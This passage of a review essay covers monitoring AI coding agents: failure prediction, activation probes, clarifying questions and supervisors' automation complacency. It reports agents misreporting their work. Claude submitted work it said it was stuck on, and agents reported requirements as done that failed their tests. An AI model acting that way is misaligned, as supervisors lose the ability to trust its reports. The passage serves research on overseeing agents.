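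The retest also exposed a flaw in measuring early prediction at a set fraction of a run, as researchers often do. A harness can't identify the 25% point during a run because the final length isn't known yet. Automata scored 0.630 at that point but 0.566 after a fixed number of steps that covered about as much of the run. The final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the apparent gain came from information that isn't available during a run. The halfway figures for stated confidence may be inflated in the same way.

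Stronger models seem to fail in less visible ways. In a third dataset, which covers 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause. If it is, behavioral monitors will work worse on current agents than on most of the agents in these studies.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, points the same way. It used single attempts by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A difficulty score based on 16 other models had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the run reached about 0.62. In comparisons between different models on the same task, the predictors scored about 0.60, while the model's identity alone gave 0.72. When the weaker model had succeeded and the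 stronger one had failed, the predictors scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. The predictors were not given the model's identity, but they seem to have detected it from the model's behavior.

Different causes of failure call for different responses. If the task is too hard, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should replace it. After a bad run, trying again may be enough. Bad runs are common, but current monitors can't reliably identify them. In a smaller dataset of repeated runs by two older Llama models, differences between attempts accounted for 42% of the variation in results.

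### The same test on activations

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations could identify failing runs that its behavior didn't. They trained linear probes to predict whether SWE-bench Verified runs from Silva and colleagues' dataset would end in failure, using activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten steps. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna, where guessing would score 0.5. Only one combination of layer and step was significantly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.551 on Qwen3.6.

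The probes could have learned to recognize the code repository or the length of the text instead of signs of failure, since the activations identified the repository almost perfectly and closely tracked length. On Laguna, a baseline that used only length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, even though the baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

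The Laguna test was sensitive enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above roughly 0.55, but not a weaker signal. It also covered only the first ten steps of runs that often last more than fifty, when an agent has had little time to lose its understanding of the task.

These results are compatible with those of Silva and colleagues, whose probes estimated the state of the code throughout the run. Two attempts at the same task can differ in whether the latest edit broke a test, and a probe might detect that even if it can't predict how the run will end. But Silva and colleagues pooled their AUROCs over tasks, so part of their signal may also reflect task difficulty.

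### When stopping a run pays

The usual purpose of early prediction is to save money by stopping runs that will fail. To find out how good a monitor has to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded Laguna runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy chose one of 250 tasks, drew a recorded attempt at random and deducted the attempt's tokens from the budget. The goal was to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget ran out.

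It worked well to choose tasks that another model had often solved. Also letting a version of Automata stop runs after five steps didn't improve the results. The average number of solved tasks fell by 0.6 to 4.2, which could be due to chance. The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In the Qwen3-Coder dataset, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

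A failure predictor must be very accurate to justify stopping runs early, because stopping a bad run saves only the tokens it had yet to use, while stopping a good run loses a solution and the tokens already used on it. A policy that chooses easy tasks first also leaves fewer bad runs to stop.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report better results with a monitor that waits 20 steps before it can raise an alarm. They trained it partly on pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task at similar stages. With a target of stopping no more than 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6–20.4% of tokens across four models. The largest saving was on Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. This suggests that later evidence and better training help, but the team measured savings over all tasks, so some of the gain may still reflect task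 difficulty.

With a looser target of 25% false alarms, restarting the agent from scratch after an alarm raised the share of tasks solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Giving the restarted agent the earlier attempt's edits, which it could inspect and use or ignore, raised the share to 71.8%. A supervisor who rejects a failing run therefore has reason to keep its edits.

The 0.84–0.93 threshold need not apply to a monitor that alerts a person, because a warning doesn't have to end the run. A false alarm takes some of the supervisor's attention, while a correct warning may keep a serious mistake out of the product. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds the problem when there is one, and catching a forgotten instruction saves two hours. Checking then saves time overall if more than 5/120, or about 4%, of warnings are correct. But people also start to ignore warnings that are usually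 wrong, so a false alarm does more harm than the five minutes lost.

A monitor still has to do better than checking runs at random. If its within-task AUROC is 0.5, it does no better than chance at identifying which of several attempts at the same task has gone wrong. It may still identify which tasks are difficult enough to watch closely, and it can do this before the agent starts.

### Interrupting a run that would have succeeded

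Acting on a correct prediction of failure may not help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure at each step, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the agent was likely to fail.

| Tasks | Agent's model | No critic | Best result with critic |
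|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions (HotPotQA) | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Research questions (HotPotQA) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Research questions (HotPotQA) | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| General assistance (GAIA) | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 |

*Share of tasks completed, in percent.*

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

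$$p\,r - (1 - p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on the household tasks, *r* was about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, and the expected gain was 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same rates would have lowered its success by 22 points.

On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps. The agent often had the right answer, but abandoned it after the harness undid its action and did not return to it. For Qwen-3-8B, interrupting at random about as often as the critic did was nearly as harmful, with a success rate of 49% compared with 51%. Interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have gained 4 to 8 points, so better prediction would have had limited value.

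None of these tasks involved coding, and the warnings didn't give the agent any new facts. A supervisor can do better by reading the log or questioning a copy of the session first, then interrupting only with a specific correction, such as the instruction the agent has forgotten. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

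### Failure is only a proxy

An agent can fail without losing any understanding. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each task required changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. The agents lacked knowledge of the field or of how the software fits together, so they had probably never understood the problem.

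This limits what the low within-task AUROCs can tell us. Suppose that 10% of failed runs involve a loss of understanding and no successful runs do. A monitor that detects every loss, and gives all other runs the same score, would rank failures above successes with an AUROC of only

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

That is about what the early monitors achieved, so a test based on failure can't distinguish a perfect detector of lost understanding from a poor predictor of failure.

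Some behavior is also ambiguous. An agent that rereads a file after compaction may be recovering what it lost, but a monitor that treats every repeated read as a bad sign would flag it. The refund agent that has forgotten to leave the customer database alone, however, might finish quickly, with no errors or repetition.

A better test would use loss of understanding itself as the label. Matched sessions with and without an instruction, like those suggested for training a probe, would provide that label. A good monitor should give higher scores to the sessions that lack the instruction.

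## When agents stop and ask for help

An agent can stop and ask its supervisor a question. The supervisor then learns what the agent is unsure about and has control while the agent waits for the answer. A monitor infers from the outside that a run may be going wrong. If it gives only a risk score, the supervisor still has to find the problem and decide whether to step in.

To ask a useful question, an agent has to get through four steps:

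1. Notice that something is missing.
2. Judge that it can't find the answer itself, for instance in the code or the session log.
3. Decide that the answer is worth an interruption.
4. Phrase a question that the supervisor can answer.

Suppose the refund agent reaches the case of a customer whose card has expired, and nobody has told it where the money should go. It has to notice the gap, search the code for an existing policy, and weigh the supervisor's time against the risk of a wrong guess. Then it should ask whether the money should become store credit or go to a bank account. A general question like "Are there any other requirements for refunds?" would probably not get the answer it needs.

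### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of interrupting. If *p* is the chance that its best guess is right, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of the interruption, it should ask when

$$(1 - p)L > c.$$

Suppose the agent estimates that store credit is 70% likely to be right. A wrong guess would take two hours to fix, and answering a question would take the supervisor ten minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 95%, the expected loss would be only 6 minutes, so it should guess.

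An overconfident agent therefore asks fewer questions. If it states 95% confidence when its guesses are right 70% of the time, it will not ask, although asking would save 26 minutes on average. The stakes matter as much as the confidence. If a wrong guess took 40 hours to fix, the expected loss at 95% confidence would be two hours, and the agent should ask. For this reason, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to fixed confidence thresholds. Its method weighs the expected gain from each question against the effort it requires from the user.

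The simple rule assumes that the answer settles the matter and arrives in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model what happens when it comes late. Let $C(t)$ be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information. The value of an answer is then at most

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)).$$

In the refund example, an answer is worth 36 minutes at the start. Once 80% of the work so far depends on the guess, an answer is worth at most 7.2 minutes, which is less than the time lost to the interruption.

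To measure this, the researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point in the run, in a message that began with something like "By the way, I should have mentioned". The table covers two of their three benchmarks.

| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use: goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
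| General tool use: input data | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Pro: goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-bench Pro: constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Pro: input data | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

*Chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.*

On the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the run. On the coding tasks, even an answer at the 90% mark beat no answer, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each coding row covered only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, and some of the coding tasks were so short that every message arrived at the first action, which hides part of the effect of delay. Still, the results give a supervisor of a coding agent good reason to supply a missing constraint late in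 a run.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI (2026), tests whether agents know when to ask for help. The researchers took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve, half from SWE-bench Pro and half requiring database queries. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task. Of these gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defined "quick".

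The agent had a tool for asking a human questions, but a language model answered them. The model compared each question with the list of planted gaps and returned the answer if the question targeted one of them, or "irrelevant question" if not. The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without this tool, so lucky guesses could add little to the scores.

Scale AI's follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* by Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), sums up the gap. With full information, agents solved 80–90% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. With partial information and the asking tool, the best solved around 30%. The software half was harder still:

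| Model | Solved with full information | Solved with the asking tool | Gaps the agent asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

The success rates understate the agents' judgment, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. If an agent had an independent 0.7 chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 24% of attempts (0.7⁴). The share of gaps an agent asked about is more informative for a supervisor, and on the software tasks that share was under 40% for every model.

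Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify over 3,600 failures, and different models failed at different steps. The GPT models mostly failed at the first step. They rarely detected a gap and instead built on wrong beliefs, so the asking tool made little difference. Claude often noticed a problem but did nothing about it. In 45% of its failures in one category, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. On database tasks, Gemini asked more often, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer.

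Software tasks also seem to make agents more likely to fail at the second step. The researchers suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they treat a plausible default as the answer. The refund agent might assume that this shop offers store credit because most shops do, and never ask.

These results date from the spring of 2026, and newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3, well above the 24% it solved in the original tests, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. But the newest models score far above Opus 4.6 on the same list. Some of that gap may come from better problem-solving, and success in one of three attempts is an easier standard than a supervisor would apply to a single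 run.

### Prompting and training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues tested whether instructions could help agents in commercial harnesses. Claude Code and Codex both have built-in tools for asking questions, but the agents seldom used them. Some harnesses strongly discourage questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. This is bad for supervisors because an agent is most likely to lose understanding of the task while it is writing code.

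The researchers added a second asking tool and detailed guidance on when and how to use it. Codex, with GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of the tasks to 53%. In the most effective version of the guidance, the researchers told Codex that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, which raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded better when the researchers no longer allowed it to infer answers from the codebase, which suggests that it had been failing at the second step.

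Every task in this test had several gaps, so an instruction to ask questions was nearly always good advice. Many ordinary tasks have no such gaps, and the same instruction could lead an agent to ask many needless questions.

Training can reward the choice of question as well as the act of asking. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, the model also earned the share of gaps it had found. Leaving that final reward aside, a question with a chance *q* of being relevant pays off when

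$$0.3q - 0.1(1 - q) > 0,$$

or when *q* is above 0.25. The model therefore had an incentive to ask even when it expected to be wrong more often than not. The measure of success was an F1 score that combines the last two columns of the table above. According to Elfeki and colleagues, it rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, though each test set had just 30 tasks.

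Other work from 2026 focuses on filtering questions. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs for the same request and asks about points where they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary. CONTRA keeps only questions whose answers would change what the code does. With four models, it identified the necessary questions more accurately than the methods it was compared with, and it also did better than Claude Code. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains agents with rewards based on how much a piece of information affects success and whether a user could supply it. In that work, results often didn't improve with more questions and sometimes got worse.

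### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's usage study from February 2026 counted how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 500,000 real sessions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more on complex goals, but less often than it asked. Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping and interrupting:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
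|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or tell it something technical it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
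| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex goals as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before starting, may affect the numbers.

The table supports that caution. Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a request, and offering a choice of approaches is often polite rather than necessary. Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections that the agent hadn't obtained by asking. The agent may have once had some of that context and lost it, but the study doesn't separate those cases.

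### Why the number of questions says little

Suppose a job has ten points where an agent needs something from its supervisor. One agent asks ten questions, eight of them at those points. Another also asks ten, but only one of them at those points. Their question counts are the same, but the second agent guesses at nine of the points and wastes the supervisor's time with nine unnecessary questions.

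*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge when clarification is worthwhile. In its tests, methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they told vague instructions from clear ones. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions.

Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT's first question came 43% of the way through a session and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which is probably late for a question about the goal. GPT asked most often but completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that Claude asked better questions.

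An agent can also ask the right person and still not get the information it needs. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues held different parts of the requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When colleagues put off answering, agents failed to follow up. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests. Giving two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests they passed by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. A harness could at least keep a list of unanswered questions outside the agent's context, so that the agent can't lose them.

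### Missing and forgotten information

Elfeki et al. and Gulati et al. both withheld information from the start, so their agents had nothing to forget. A missing fact often leaves a visible gap, such as an undefined term or a password the agent doesn't have, but the agent usually has to come across the gap while working on the task. When Elfeki et al. let Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the task description.

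An agent that forgets an instruction may not notice that anything is missing. If a refund agent has lost the instruction to leave the live customer database alone, it fails to recognize that it needs to ask for help, so its ability to write a good question is no use.

High stakes can still lead an agent to ask when it remembers no rule against an action. Suppose an unauthorized change to the live records would take 40 hours to repair, and the agent is 99% sure that the change is allowed. The expected loss is 24 minutes, more than the ten-minute interruption, so the agent should ask. At 99.9%, the expected loss is 2.4 minutes, and it would go ahead. A harness can avoid depending on the agent's estimate by requiring approval for every change to the live database, though supervisors may get used to approving these requests without reading them.

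A harness could also help an agent notice that it has lost information. If the compacted context includes a note that the user set two restrictions on the database but doesn't list them, the agent can tell that they are missing. It should then search the session log before it asks anyone. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could delete an instruction from saved sessions, leave a note that it existed in half of them, and count how often the agent looks it up or asks.

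Sometimes an agent asks about something it has forgotten. *CONTRA* lists asking questions that the user has already answered among the faults of coding agents. These questions waste time, but they are also evidence that the agent has lost or overlooked something it was told. For example, a supervisor might say that refunds to expired cards become store credit, and an hour later the agent might ask where those refunds should go. A harness could compare each new question with the user's earlier messages and flag repeats, which would give the supervisor a reason to check what else the agent has lost.

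## Why supervisors miss failures of automation

A harness can flag a suspicious question, but the flag helps only if the supervisor looks into it. Human-factors researchers have studied for more than forty years why people supervising automated systems often don't check for problems, or check and still miss them. Much of their evidence comes from simulated flight and navigation. Experiments with people supervising coding agents have only recently begun to appear.

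### Complacency, automation bias and situation awareness

Suppose the refund agent has started to mistakenly treat the amounts in the ledger as dollars. Its supervisor has merged its last thirty patches without trouble and doesn't open the new one. If the agent's actual error rate was high enough to justify opening the patch, the supervisor's failure to do so is automation complacency.

Another supervisor opens the patch and remembers that the ledger stores amounts in cents. But the agent confidently wrote in a comment that the amounts are in dollars, so the supervisor decides that they must have misremembered. This is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's output in place of other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, like this one, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm.

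A third supervisor has spent three hours on other work. The refund totals look odd, but the supervisor no longer knows which modules the agent has changed or what it was trying to do. Human-factors researchers say a supervisor in this position is "out of the loop" and has lost situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening in a system and what it means.

The remedies differ. A complacent supervisor needs to look more often. Looking more often won't help much against automation bias unless the supervisor finds independent evidence, such as the number the ledger returns for a five-dollar payment. A supervisor who is out of the loop needs time to catch up.

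Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for overreliance on automation in general, which can cause both monitoring failures and biased decisions.

### What competes for the supervisor's attention

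According to the attention account, people miss failures because they have other things to do. Checking a system that has been working well takes time from a task that visibly needs it, so people gradually check the system less often. If this is right, people should stop missing failures when they have nothing else to look at.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low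 every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues describe this as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

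The experiment's result is at least partly about consistency, because the constant condition included a routine whose reliability stayed low. Writers often cite it as proof only that people trust reliable machines too much. A coding agent that errs at a steady rate might also make its supervisor less vigilant, even if the rate is fairly high.

Even a supervisor with only one task can start to miss failures over time. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, applies this to self-driving cars that rely on a human driver to take over in an emergency. The flight simulation's sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so its results don't contradict Bainbridge.

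Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and can't be prevented by training or instructions. Telling developers to review agents' code more carefully, or adding a second reviewer, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem alone.

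### When missing a failure is reasonable

Human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure doesn't prove a supervisor was complacent. Someone with several tasks can't watch all of them continuously, so even an ideal observer will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a rare failure occurs. A person is complacent only if they check less often than the ideal observer would.

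The five-minute check discussed earlier saves two hours whenever it finds a forgotten instruction, so it saves time overall only if it finds one more than about 4% of the time. If the refund agent forgets an instruction in 1% of runs, the ideal supervisor skips the check and misses all of these failures without being complacent. If the agent forgets one in 10% of runs, a supervisor who skips the check is complacent. If a violation would take 40 hours to repair, the check is worthwhile even when the agent forgets an instruction in only 1% of runs.

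*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of test to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model rates how efficient each way of dividing attention is and finds the most efficient one. The best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was in this simulation. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so.

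The objection therefore makes missed failures weaker evidence of complacency, though the failures still go unnoticed. It also means that nobody can call a coding agent's supervisor complacent without knowing how often the agent loses understanding, which nobody has measured well. If the supervisor is already checking at the ideal rate, the only ways to catch more failures are to make each check take less time and effort or to direct checks to the runs that need them.

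### Taking over after a long absence

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to deal with it. Bainbridge pointed out an irony in how designers automate routine work and leave a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires understanding the process, but people develop both by doing the work that the designers have automated. Physical skills also deteriorate without use.

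Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled industrial processes by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who has to step in because the automation has just failed doesn't get that time.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions in a specialist field. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

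This suggests that a developer who chooses between two designs for the refund module will be better prepared to repair it than one who only approves the finished code, even if both spend the same time looking at the screen.

### How developers say they supervise agents

Interviews with 17 developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues indicate that many developers have already moved out of the loop. Those interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They usually suspected that an agent had drifted off course only from a crude sign, such as an unusually long run.

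Besides trusting passing tests, the developers used three other shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One developer said of the work in between, "I don't care what it does".
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of changed functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

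Relying on the plan is especially risky when an agent loses understanding of its task, because the plan records what the agent intended at the start. Woolford and Suzuki's agents abandoned their original design after compaction. A supervisor who compares such an agent's plan with the request will find nothing wrong.

The developer who read every line of Go put real effort into it but didn't know enough to recognize a mistake, so this wasn't complacency in the usual sense. Others described being similarly unfamiliar with code in languages they knew well. One spent quite a while trying to make a tiny change, such as adjusting a font size, because the agent had written the code.

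These accounts rely on what developers remember doing and don't show how many errors they missed by taking shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues held the interviews in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick look may have been enough.

### How many errors reviewers catch

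Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the functions were correct, two had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, question the agent and, at any time, reopen the full list of requirements.

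They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a different set of defects could have given a very different average.

Most participants did check the code. In the easiest task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

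| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Any | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

*Participants fixed two more defects without a test aimed at the requirements.*

The largest loss came from overly general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. An agent that has lost an instruction would be no help, because it would check the code against only the requirements it still has. In five cases, the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen and didn't recognize it.

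Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A sensible decision to save effort doesn't easily explain these ratings, because people who knowingly skip a check should be less sure of the result. One participant did say that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve more work, which is a fair reason to skip a check.

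Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their ratings of confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

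Programming skill helped, but the seven advanced programmers still fixed only 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that practice with automation doesn't eliminate complacency.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. One person had told them something similar in an earlier round of 12 interviews: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

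The 39% figure isn't an estimate of how many agent errors developers catch at work. The functions were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and mistakes had no consequences. Real patches are longer, though a developer may know the codebase better than these participants knew their tasks. The participants also had every requirement in writing, whereas a supervisor who told the refund agent three hours ago to leave the customer database alone may have forgotten the instruction too.

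### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at supervising agents the more they do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). When an agent keeps asking for approval, people learn to approve without reading. They also get less practice at looking for and judging evidence, so they become less able to spot a bad request. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless supervision could affect later models, because developers often train models on human feedback.

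This position paper bases its argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Much of that research concerns other kinds of automation or other uses of AI, such as essay writing. For coding agents, the paper draws on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes more direct evidence from randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they were not significantly faster. Supervisors need all three skills, but the developers were learning something new, and people may lose established skills more slowly. None of this work followed the same supervisors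 over months to see whether they caught fewer errors.

### Periodic manual work

Giving some of the work back to the supervisor from time to time is an established way to prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. The paper's model, a simulated neural network, reproduces this effect and the effect of varying reliability.

A coding agent's supervisor might write one function or test by hand every hour or so, preferably in the part of the code that the agent is changing. To write a refund test, the supervisor would have to look up what the ledger returns, and would find out that it holds cents. The exercise could catch the agent's mistake directly, as well as maintain the supervisor's skills and knowledge of the code. Writing a test for an unrelated helper function would only maintain the skills and knowledge.

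Some developers already do something similar. One interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wrote the central part of the code personally when the agent's plan was heading in the wrong direction. But none of these studies tested whether manual work helps people catch coding agents' errors, and doing the work by hand uses up some of the time the agent saves.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognize fatigue. On long jobs, though, each new supervisor has to learn what the agent has done and what its instructions were. Training has weaker support, given the finding that it doesn't prevent automation bias.

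### Planted faults

A company could also plant faults in agents' work and see whether supervisors catch them. This would make faults less rare, so supervisors would find them more often when they looked, and they would learn which ones they had missed.

Showing supervisors how they performed may help them catch more failures. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognized more of the defects. One participant concluded that there "might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly. Participants' confidence hardly changed. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some or all of the improvement.

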